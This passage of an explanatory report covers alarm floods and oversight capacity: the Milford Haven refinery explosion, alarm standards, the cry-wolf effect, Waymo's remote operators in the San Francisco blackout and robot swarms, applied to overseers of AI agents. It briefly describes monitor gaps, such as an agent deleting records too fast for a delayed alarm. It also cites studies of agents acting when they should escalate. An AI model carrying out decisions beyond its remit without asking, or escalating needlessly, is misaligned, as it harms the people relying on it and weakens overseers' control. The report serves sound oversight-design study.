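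The explosion came about five hours after the trouble began. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbon into the vessel until it was full, and the liquid then flowed through the pressure relief system towards the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off excess gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke at the drum that should have caught it. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped, reached a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded. The fires burned until Tuesday evening. Repairs cost about £48 million, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

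HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours. The widely reported figure for the last 11 minutes is 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read them, let alone act on them. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* describes how operators in such conditions often give up on the alarm system and acknowledge alarms without looking.

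HSE concluded that the operators tried to keep the cracker running when they should have shut it down. Meanwhile, liquid was entering a vessel but not leaving by the normal route. The operators might have noticed this if they had seen the two flow readings side by side, but the control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process. They had hours to shut the cracker down, so the lack of a clear picture of what was happening was a much bigger problem than a lack of time.

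### Why one fault sets off many alarms

Suppose a vessel's outlet valve sticks shut while the pump feeding it keeps running. The level in the vessel rises, then the pressure, and the flow out drops. The next vessel runs low, the pump beyond it cuts out for lack of liquid, and a heater overheats because too little liquid is flowing through it. Each of these six changes sets off an alarm, but the alarms may not identify the stuck valve as the cause.

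An operator who answers the six alarms one at a time may make matters worse. The obvious response to a low level in the second vessel is to send more liquid, which fills the blocked vessel faster. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents that run a chemical process, therefore warns against treating each alarm as a separate problem. Acknowledging an alarm only stops the noise, and the vessel goes on filling.

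Alarm floods are easy to overlook because most faults don't cause them. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) simulated faults in telephone and data networks laid out on maps of real internet backbones. The median fault raised 3 alarms, but one in ten raised more than 41, and the worst raised 103. If an overseer can keep up with alarms on an ordinary day, that is little evidence that they could keep up during a serious fault.

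### The limits on alarm rates

The accident led HSE to look harder at alarms across the industry. The main guidance documents that followed are EEMUA 191 (from a British association of equipment users), ISA-18.2 (an American standard) and IEC 62682 (its international counterpart). Under ISA-18.2, as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a signal counts as an alarm only if it indicates an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", so a message that a pump has started as planned belongs in a log. HSE adds that each alarm needs a defined response and must come early enough for the operator to carry it out.

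*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, compiles the numerical limits for one operator's console.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Largest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
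| Alarms still active after about a day | under 5 (under 10 in EEMUA 191) | more than 20 |

The average of one alarm per ten minutes comes from an estimate of how long an operator needs to understand a problem, correct it and see the measurement start to recover. At that pace, one person would need almost 46 hours to handle the 275 alarms from the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven. An *alarm flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven in those 11 minutes was about 250 per ten minutes.

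The overseer of the billing agents received 109 alarms a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is 2.3 every ten minutes, which would count as poor in a refinery. Even the refinery target of 48 alarms in eight hours would be too high, because this overseer has time for only 30 reviews of 16 minutes each. The IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to calibrate the figures for themselves, and an overseer who has to read code before answering an alarm will need a lower limit than a refinery operator who has to close a valve.

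Average alarm rates also don't show how an alarm system performs during an upset, when it matters most. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset. Automation increases the contrast between these periods. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes operators who spend long periods only watching, then suddenly become essential when an alarm sounds. HSE set a separate target of no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. OE Digital calls this target challenging and cites an offshore platform with more than 10,000 configured alarms.

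To decide which alarm to handle first, operators need to know how bad the consequence is and how long they have to prevent it. Suppose one alarm warns of $500,000 of damage in two hours and another of $20,000 of damage in ten minutes, and each takes five minutes to deal with. The operator should handle the $20,000 alarm first, because the other can safely wait five minutes. The ranking by loss averted per minute would put the $500,000 alarm first unless it took account of deadlines. The standards set a target of about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high, because a high priority doesn't help operators choose between alarms if most of them have it.

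A plant can meet all these limits by raising its thresholds until few alarms sound, but it will then miss more real problems. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, describes organisations with very good safety records that instead stop work to investigate weak signals and accept many more false alarms than is usual in refineries and chemical plants. That policy suits places where people have time to stop and investigate, but during an alarm flood the same threshold would produce far more alarms than the operator could handle.

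Even a well-designed alarm does not guarantee a response. HSE's *Control systems* puts the typical failure rate for operator action at one in ten occasions, and at best one in a hundred. Plants therefore back up the operator with an automatic cut-off. In *OperAItor*'s process, an alarm comes first, an interlock (which acts without waiting for a person) follows if conditions worsen, and the whole plant stops if the interlock is not enough.

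### Deadbands, delays and suppression

Some alarms repeat because a measurement hovers around its limit. Engineers call these *chattering* alarms and usually fix them with a *deadband*, a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that ends it. In *OperAItor*'s version of the rule, a high alarm with limit *L* and deadband *h* starts when the measurement reaches *L* and ends only when it falls below *L* − *h*. Suppose a tank's limit is 80% and successive readings are 79.8, 80.1, 79.9, 80.2, 79.7 and 80.3. The operator gets three alarms without a deadband, but only one with a deadband of 3 points. That alarm starts as early as the first of the three and lasts until the level drops below 77%. But if the tank normally sits at 78%, the alarm will stay on even when the level returns to normal, and operators will learn to ignore it.

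A *delay timer* holds an alarm back until the measurement has stayed past its limit for a set time. It removes brief false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose splashing sets off a tank's high-level alarm 40 times a day, each time for 5 seconds on average, and the share of splashes that last longer than *d* seconds is e^(−*d*/5). In a real emergency, the tank overflows 180 seconds after it reaches the limit, or 140 seconds if it fills unusually fast. The operator needs 120 seconds to stop the flow.

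| Delay | False alarms a day | Time left, usual filling | Time left, fast filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 180 seconds | 140 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 2 | 165 seconds | 125 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 0.1 | 150 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 60 seconds | almost none | 120 seconds | 80 seconds |

A delay of 15 seconds is the best of the four because it removes 95% of the false alarms and still leaves enough time in both emergencies. Another 15 seconds would spare the operator two more false alarms a day, but the tank would overflow whenever it filled fast. Engineers could lower the limit to recover the lost time, but the level would then cross it more often in normal use.

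Other alarms are accurate but useless in the plant's present condition. When operators stop a pump for maintenance, they already know that no liquid is flowing through it. *Suppression by operating state* switches off the low-flow alarm while the pump is meant to be idle. Operators can also *shelve* an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The time limit matters because people forget what they have hidden and can then mistake silence for safety, as the Zurich controller did when he believed the visual alert was working.

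Alarm suppression depends on the control system having accurate information about the plant's state. At Milford Haven the system showed the wrong position for a crucial valve, so any suppression rule that relied on that reading could have hidden alarms the operators needed. *Principles for alarm systems design*, the Norwegian guidance, recommends a separate display of *key alarms*, a small selection that must include every important safety alarm and stay usable during an overload.

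### Grouping alarms by cause

Deadbands and delays deal with one alarm at a time, so they do little about the six genuine alarms from a stuck valve. The operator needs software that groups the six as one problem. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026) tested a method that links alerts by the order in which they occur and presents each linked group as one. On failures in companies' computer systems, it cut the median number of alerts per incident from 1,658 to 12. In 20 of the 25 incidents, a language model that read the groups reached a full or partial diagnosis, typically 16 hours before the administrators would have reacted. It reached no such diagnosis in the other five, so a short list can still leave out what the reader needs.

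Finding the cause within a group is harder than forming the group. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used 200 simulated incidents to compare eleven ways of naming the faulty device, five of which are in the table.

| Method | Correct first choice | Correct in 12 power failures |
|---|---|---|
| Device with the earliest critical alarm | 65% | 0 |
| Language model that can query the network map | 62.5% | 0 |
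| Language model that reads the alarms | 60% | 0 |
| Trace back through the network, using alarm times | 57.5% | 10 |
| Trace back through the network, ignoring times | 50.5% | 12 |

The simplest rule, choosing the earliest critical alarm, did best overall, but Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that it succeeded mainly because their simulation often marked the faulty device's own alarm as critical. Choosing the earliest alarm of any kind was right only 42.5% of the time. On recorded alarms from a real network, the earliest alarm was of a type that could have started the burst in 77% of cases. However, the researchers had to work out the causes themselves and assumed that a cause comes before its effects, which also favours the rule.

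In a power failure, the site without power cannot send an alarm, so every alarm comes from a working device that has lost contact with it. A method that picks from the list of alarms cannot find the cause, because the failed site is not on the list. The two successful methods used the connections between devices to find what the ones sending alarms had in common. The language model with access to the map could have done the same, but it queried recent network changes more than anything else, and its first choices were almost the same as those of the model without the map.

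Language models may be more useful in a plant if their designers tell them what to look for. During an alarm flood, the system in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) receives reports shortened by priority. It is told to reason about where material is accumulating, which was the question that mattered at Milford Haven, and to leave alone any disturbance that will correct itself. Before acting, it can simulate a proposed action to check whether the plant stays within its limits. This comes close to giving the overseer a baseline run in advance. But the simulation assumes that the equipment is working normally, so a shut valve that reads as open could make a dangerous plan look safe.

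### The cry-wolf effect

Designers usually set alarm limits low because a missed alarm can lead to deaths, while a false one wastes a few minutes. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how most alarms then turn out to be false, so operators trust them less and respond slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

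Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true usually gains less than the better of two simpler policies, answering every alarm or answering none. Suppose answering an alarm costs $10 and saves $100 if the alarm is true, and 25 of 100 alarms are true. Answering all 100 costs $1,000 and saves $2,500, a gain of $1,500. Answering 25 at random catches about 6 true alarms and gains only about $375. If fewer than 10% of the alarms were true, the best policy would be to answer none. An overseer who has time to answer only 25 alarms can do better than choosing at random only by finding out which ones are likely to be true.

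In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, who worked on two or three tasks at once, one of them with the help of an alarm. Either 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. When participants could not check whether an alarm was true, most of those for whom half or fewer were true left a significant number unanswered. When they could check alarms against other data, their tendency to ignore alarms because many were false became much smaller, even if checking took more effort. However, the benefit depended on workload, as an extra task changed how people responded.

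In the earlier example of a good monitor, only 8% of alarms were true, far below the lowest share that Manzey and colleagues tested. They also describe an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true but slowly when 25% were. No single threshold will hold for every job, but 8% is far below both figures. An overseer is likely to answer more true alarms from a monitor that shows its evidence, such as the changed line of code beside the old documentation, than from one that shows only a score.

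The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts from live operations, 47% of which were false. Centres with more false alerts had no more ignored or delayed responses to true ones, and no more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert. They can check each alert on a radar screen, so the result fits Manzey and colleagues' finding about checking. The centres may have differed in other ways, but the study observed professionals at work, whereas most of the laboratory participants were students with little at stake.

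Ignoring alarms can help with other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as its false alarms increased, but they got better at their simultaneous flying task. But in the driving study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether or not they were reliable, so improving an alarm does not by itself make people use it.

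### Alarms for agents without a normal state

A refinery tank's safe range stays the same from day to day, but what is normal for an AI agent depends on its task. Changing 400 files in an hour is normal while an agent moves a database and worrying while it writes a help page. Deadbands and delays therefore suit only the few measurements that mean the same thing across tasks, such as money spent or the share of payments that fail. A company that tracks failed payments could use a 15-second delay for the same reason the tank's operators do.

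Delaying the alarm would be a mistake for single acts. The tank's alarm can wait because the level stays high until someone deals with it, but an agent can delete a table of customer records in less than a second and then carry on normally. An alarm that goes off only when a condition lasts would not go off for the deletion.

If each agent has a declared task, the monitor can suppress alarms about mass changes for the agent that moves the database but not for the one that writes help pages. The declaration can be wrong, just as the valve reading was. It is safer to take the task from the overseer's assignment than from the agent's account of what it is doing, and never to suppress alarms about irreversible acts.

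The rules about the overseer need less adjustment, because the overseer is a person in both settings. An alarm about an agent should still call for a definite response, leave enough time for that response, and include the facts needed to check the alarm. A limit on alarms per hour also makes sense, provided the company measures how long its own reviews take.

Grouping alarms by cause matters at least as much among agents as in a plant. Suppose the monitor flags the dozen billing agents that relied on the note about dollars. Reviewing them one by one would use 12 of the day's 30 reviews and leave the note in place. Ranking them by severity would not reveal the note either, because the note itself raised no alarm. To find it, the overseer has to look up what all twelve agents read before they went wrong, which is possible only if the company has kept a record.

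## Driverless taxis that ask one operator for help

Refinery engineers decide in advance which measurements will alert the operator, while driverless taxi companies leave much of that decision to the car's software. Nobody watches each car continuously, and the software contacts a person when it encounters something it can't interpret. AI agents can likewise run alone until they escalate a question. The arrangement lets a few people serve thousands of cars, but it failed in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut caused many cars to request help at once.

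### What the operator may do

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, explained its procedure in *Fleet response* (2024). For example, a car that reaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern might ask an operator which lane they close. The operator sees live video from the car, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, then sends an answer. Operators can also tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle. The car's software drives throughout and can reject the advice.

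Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) adds that operators answer requests from cars rather than choosing which cars to look at. An operator usually answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. While it waits for an answer, the car keeps working on the problem, and Waymo reports that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an operator answers.

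Companies differ in how much operators can do beyond giving advice. In the same set of letters, Tesla told the senator that its operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's operators are still drivers "in a very real sense". A car waiting for a yes or no will often do whatever the answer implies, so the operator has more influence than the word "advice" suggests.

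According to Waymo's letter, about 70 operators were on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Not all the cars are on the road at once. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour around the clock. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars would be moving at a time, or 23 per operator. Waymo keeps its exact ratio confidential. The February figures may also be out of date, because Waymo served six cities then and was deploying cars to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In China, Pony.ai has gone from one remote safety operator per 20 cars to one per 30, as Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026) reports.

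These ratios are a poor measure of how busy the operators are. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often operators help their cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate an operator's fan-out.

### A queue for one operator

Suppose one operator serves 40 cars. Each car asks for help once every two hours on average, and each request takes one minute to answer. The operator receives 20 requests an hour and could handle 60, so is busy a third of the time. A car may still have to wait, because requests come at random and some take longer than a minute. If λ is the number of requests an hour and μ the number the operator could handle, the standard formula for random arrivals and service times is

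average wait before the operator starts = λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

With λ = 20 and μ = 60, the wait is 1/120 of an hour, or 30 seconds.

| Requests an hour | Compared with normal | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | normal | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 2 times | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 2.7 times | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 58 | 2.9 times | 97% | 29 minutes |
| 60 | 3 times | 100% | grows without limit |

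Requests rise by a factor of 2.7 between the first row and the third, but the wait rises by a factor of 18. The operator clears a backlog only in spare time, which shrinks from 40 minutes an hour to 6. An operator who seems to have plenty of time on a normal day can therefore be much closer to long waits than expected.

The formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many cars are waiting. In a fixed fleet of 40, a waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue would eventually level off. At three times the normal rate, the average wait would be a little over four minutes, and about five cars would be waiting or getting help at any moment. But if a stopped car blocks others and they ask for help too, the wait gets longer.

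The formula also assumes that cars ask for help independently. Suppose instead that all 40 cars ask at the same moment, once every two hours. The operator still averages 20 requests an hour and is busy a third of the time, but the last car waits 39 minutes. The average wait is 19.5 minutes, 39 times as long as with random arrivals, so average workload is not enough to measure this risk. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models remote help for vehicles with batched requests, although each batch comes from a single car that sends several simulated futures to different people.

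Sharing operators among more cars helps when requests bunch together by chance. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) gives a formula for the share of vehicles that find every operator busy, assuming those vehicles then go without help. At the normal request rate, that share is 25% with one operator for 40 cars but only 0.2% with ten operators for 400 cars, because ten operators are rarely all busy at once. Sharing does not add capacity per car, though, which matters when requests surge across the whole fleet. If every car asks ten times as often as usual, ten operators can answer at most 600 of 2,000 requests an hour, the same 30% limit as one operator for 40 cars.

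*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) makes a similar calculation for the whole United States. If each vehicle needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts would be enough. If an emergency produced 147,000 requests at once, there would be almost eight requests per operator.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asked an operator to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, as it explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked in smaller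 outages.

Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The company detected dark traffic signals from noon, and for some hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and operators took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

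During the 11 hours from noon, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Some reports mistook 1,593 for the number of cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the count includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often the delay in answering was to blame. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which suggests most crossings went well.

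The failures still had serious consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m., met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The hotline was a second queue, and the same event had overloaded it. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six reported on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

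Most of the 42 reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. The suspension stopped new trips but did not clear the cars already stuck, and cars returning to their depots probably still had to cross dark junctions. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Operators may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

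### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars can account for dark signals and send fewer requests for help. This is like grouping a refinery's flood of alarms by cause, since one answer can resolve hundreds of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an alert inside the company, because fifty requests from neighbouring junctions within minutes would reveal a power cut that a single request would not.

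The same approach would suit the billing agents. If the shared documentation goes offline and 60 agents ask where to find the price format, the overseer should write one answer and send it to all of them. A mistake in that answer would also reach all of them. In San Francisco, police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, so a car told to cross more decisively when the traffic lights are out must still notice an officer in the road.

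Waymo also improved its staffing for major incidents, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), but at a city hearing in March its representatives could not say how many people it had added. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, lists a system for triaging problems. More staff would help with moderate surges, but a company would need many times its normal staff to respond separately to every car in a large blackout.

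Other companies' letters to Markey describe ways to limit the damage when operators fall behind. Zoox tracks how busy its operators are and takes taxis out of service if necessary, which reduces the number of requests. Aurora's driverless trucks must be able to make themselves safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Where an agent waits matters as much as how long it waits. A billing agent that stops with a shared file locked can hold up a dozen other agents, much as a car stopped in a junction holds up traffic. It should release the file before asking for help.

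### Agents that don't know they should ask

A faster answer doesn't help if the agent never asks. The billing agent that wrote "dollars" in the shared file treated the unit as certain and had no reason to check it. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with no other work left should count its failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask the person, but this rule applies only once the agent has detected that something is missing.

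Suppose a question costs $5 of the overseer's time and always gets a correct answer, while a mistake costs $100. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. An agent that puts the chance at 2% when it is really 20% will never ask, and will lose an average of $20 per decision to save $5. The agent needs *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

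Language models often misjudge when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that overconfident models carried out decisions they should have passed to a person, while underconfident ones escalated decisions they could have handled. Escalation rates also varied substantially between models, so an overseer who switches models can't assume the new one will ask for help as often as the old one. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed for their tasks. Agents passed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Training a model with rewards for asking useful questions, not just many of them, improved both its questions and its results, including on kinds of task outside its training.

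*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tested a rule under which a weaker model hands a task to a stronger one when its estimated chance of success falls too low. In simulation, the rule worked only when the estimates were well calibrated. An agent that asks a person for help would also need well-calibrated estimates.

Driverless cars have also made mistakes that asking an operator might have helped prevent. Texas officials said that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and a recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The count does not show whether the cars failed to ask for help or received bad answers.

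In Austin in January 2026, a driverless taxi stopped and asked an operator in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, according to the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator. The operator wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The power to reject advice is a weak safeguard in such a case, because the car asked for help when it could not reliably identify what was in front of it. It can refuse a path that would hit a cyclist only if it has detected the cyclist.

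### What self-reporting saves

The argument for letting agents ask for help is that it saves a lot of attention in ordinary conditions. Forty cars running for two hours do 4,800 minutes of driving, and answering their 40 requests takes 40 minutes, less than 1% of the time needed to have one person watch each car. Watching everything would not guarantee better results, since air traffic controllers who only monitored were slower to notice conflicts in heavy traffic. According to Waymo's letter, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers had in the same areas. That figure covers the cars and their operators together, so it can't show how well the cars choose when to ask, but it makes it unlikely that the arrangement fails badly on ordinary days.

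An overseer of AI agents can keep most of this saving and still look for confident mistakes by reserving a few reviews for agents that haven't asked for help. Suppose 12 of the 100 billing agents are relying on the note about dollars, and none has asked about it. Reviewing three agents a day, chosen at random from all 100, gives about a one-in-three chance each day of including at least one of the 12. The reviewer still has to recognise the error by checking the agent's work against the old system, rather than asking the agent whether it is sure.

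## Robot swarms: when waiting improves the result

An operator can lose time by giving a robot swarm a command too soon, whereas a taxi stuck at a dark junction loses time for as long as its operator keeps it waiting. A *swarm* is a group of simple robots without a central controller. Each robot follows a few rules about its nearest neighbours, such as keeping its distance and matching their direction, and the group settles into a shared heading or formation.

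A swarm needs time to settle after a command. Suppose three robots in a row are told to head 30 degrees east of north, but compass errors leave them heading 60, 0 and 30 degrees. Every two seconds, each robot adopts the average of its own heading and those of the robots next to it. After one round the headings are 30, 30 and 15 degrees, and after four rounds they are within 2 degrees of one another. A second command during those eight seconds would bring the compass errors back, and the robots would have to start averaging again. In a larger swarm, robots that still point in different directions may also drift out of range of one another and split the group.

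Fan-out and neglect tolerance both rest on the assumption that a robot does worse the longer nobody attends to it. But a swarm that is still settling can do better if its next command comes later, an effect called *neglect benevolence*. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) gives the example of a swarm sent to a new destination. When the command came immediately, the swarm split and only four robots arrived, but when it came later, all of them did. The same swarm may need half a minute of neglect to settle and then waste an hour in the wrong place if nobody redirects it.

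### A group that should continue on its old course

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, turned this observation into a formal definition. A group is moving under an old command, and the overseer has one new command to give. Let *T*(*x*) be the time the group needs to reach the new goal if the overseer gives the command in state *x*, and let *x*(*t*) be the state after a further wait of *t*. With travel time as the measure of performance, the state *x* is neglect benevolent if there is some wait *t* for which

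*t* + *T*(*x*(*t*)) < *T*(*x*).

The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

Suppose a single number describes the group's position. The group starts at 10 and moves towards 1 at rate 1, which means that its speed equals its distance from 1. After time *t* its position is 1 + 9e^(−*t*). The overseer wants it within 0.1 of 0, but the new command works only at rate 0.2, so the group's speed will be a fifth of its distance from 0. From position *x*, the new command needs 5 ln(10*x*) time units. If the overseer waits for *t* before switching, the whole journey takes

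*t* + 5 ln(10(1 + 9e^(−*t*))).

| Wait before switching | Position at the switch | Time needed after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 4.31 | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 15.5 | 17.5 |
| 3.6 | 1.25 | 12.6 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 11.5 | 23.5 |

Waiting helps because the old command happens to move the group in the right direction faster than the new one would. At position 10, the group's speed is 9 under the old command and 2 under the new one. The advantage shrinks as the group nears 1, and at 1.25 both commands give a speed of 0.25. The group reaches 1.25 when 9e^(−*t*) = 0.25, so the best time to switch is ln 36, or about 3.6. If the deadline is 20 time units, the overseer misses it by switching at once but meets it by switching at any time between 1 and 8. Sycara reports that swarms, too, can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays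 the command.

If the new command works at rate 1 instead of 0.2, waiting increases the total time. The group's speed is then *x* under the new command and *x* − 1 under the old one, so the new command is faster at every value of *x*. Switching at once takes 4.6 time units, while waiting 3.6 units before switching takes 6.1 in total. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting helps only if the new command's rate is below 0.9.

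How quickly a swarm adopts a command depends partly on how the command spreads. Sycara compares two ways of steering a swarm through a leader robot. If the other robots recognise the leader and pass on its instruction, the swarm adopts it after about 20 rounds of communication. If the leader only shifts its neighbours' averages, without being identified as the leader, adoption takes about 4,000 rounds, but the method tolerates errors better. When a command will spread slowly, an overseer has more reason to check whether the swarm's current course is already helping.

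### Why some states always reward waiting

Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, which Sycara identifies as all stable linear time-invariant ones. In such a system,

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*,

where *x* lists the robots' positions, *u* is the command, and *A* and *B* are tables of fixed numbers. "Stable" means that under any constant command the group comes to rest at one particular state. Robots that move towards the average position of the same neighbours all the time fit this form. If they gain and lose neighbours as they move, *A* keeps changing and the theorem no longer covers them.

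A short argument shows why states that reward waiting must exist. Take the new goal and trace the old command's path backwards from it for a long time *s*. A group that starts at the far end of this path will pass exactly through the new goal on its way to the old one. An overseer who waits for *s* and then switches has the group where it should be. An overseer who switches at the start finds that, after the same time *s*, the group is still off by

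(*I* − e^(*As*))*d*,

where *d* is the difference between the new goal and the old one, and *I* is the matrix that leaves *d* unchanged. Because the system is stable, e^(*As*) shrinks towards zero as *s* grows, so the remaining error is almost the whole distance between the two goals.

Waiting can also save time when the group's state is a single number, even if both commands work at rate 1. A group that starts at −5 and heads for 1 comes within 0.1 of 0 after 1.7 time units, and the overseer can then switch commands to keep it there. If the overseer switches at the start, the group takes 3.9 time units to get that close, because it slows down as it approaches 0. The theorem guarantees only that there are some starting states where waiting helps. If the group starts at 10 instead, the overseer should still switch at once.

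Nagavalli and colleagues' algorithm finds the best time to give the command in much the same way as the table above. As Hussein and colleagues describe it, the algorithm has to compute how long the swarm would take to converge if the command came at various times. The overseer then uses the time with the lowest total. In one of Sycara's simulations, in which robots in a room changed formation, the best time was 20.6 seconds after the start, and 10.0 seconds was too early. Thome (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, also ran the calculation on physical robots, small wheeled TurtleBots that reported their positions to one another.

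### Whether people wait long enough

The idea of neglect benevolence came from an experiment on communication delays. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm found little. Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on rules that pushed close robots apart and pulled distant ones together. Each robot received the heading with a small or large error, which it corrected by averaging with its neighbours.

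Each participant did the task three times. One version had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old, so they saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The third version had the same delays, but the screen also showed where the robots would soon be.

| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
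|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The connectivity score is zero for a swarm that has split and rises as the links between robots get stronger. The delay made people give fewer commands, so the swarm had more time to settle and stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues count this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But the support is indirect. Participants found the most targets without a delay, when they gave the most commands and the swarm was least connected, so the experiment does not show that waiting improved the search.

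Participants also differed in when they switched on the spacing rules. Some switched them on early and often, which kept the swarm together and let it cover more ground but left it further off the intended heading. Others waited for the headings to settle first. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so the better time to switch on the rules depends on whether the task needs accuracy or coverage.

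In a later experiment, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, 2015) had people redirect a swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the optimum. The participants learned to come close to the optimum, but according to Li, Nam and colleagues (*Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*), they almost always gave the command too early. Switching too early is the worse mistake in the example of the group that starts at 10, where switching three time units before the best moment gives a total of 21.1 and switching three units after it gives 18.2.

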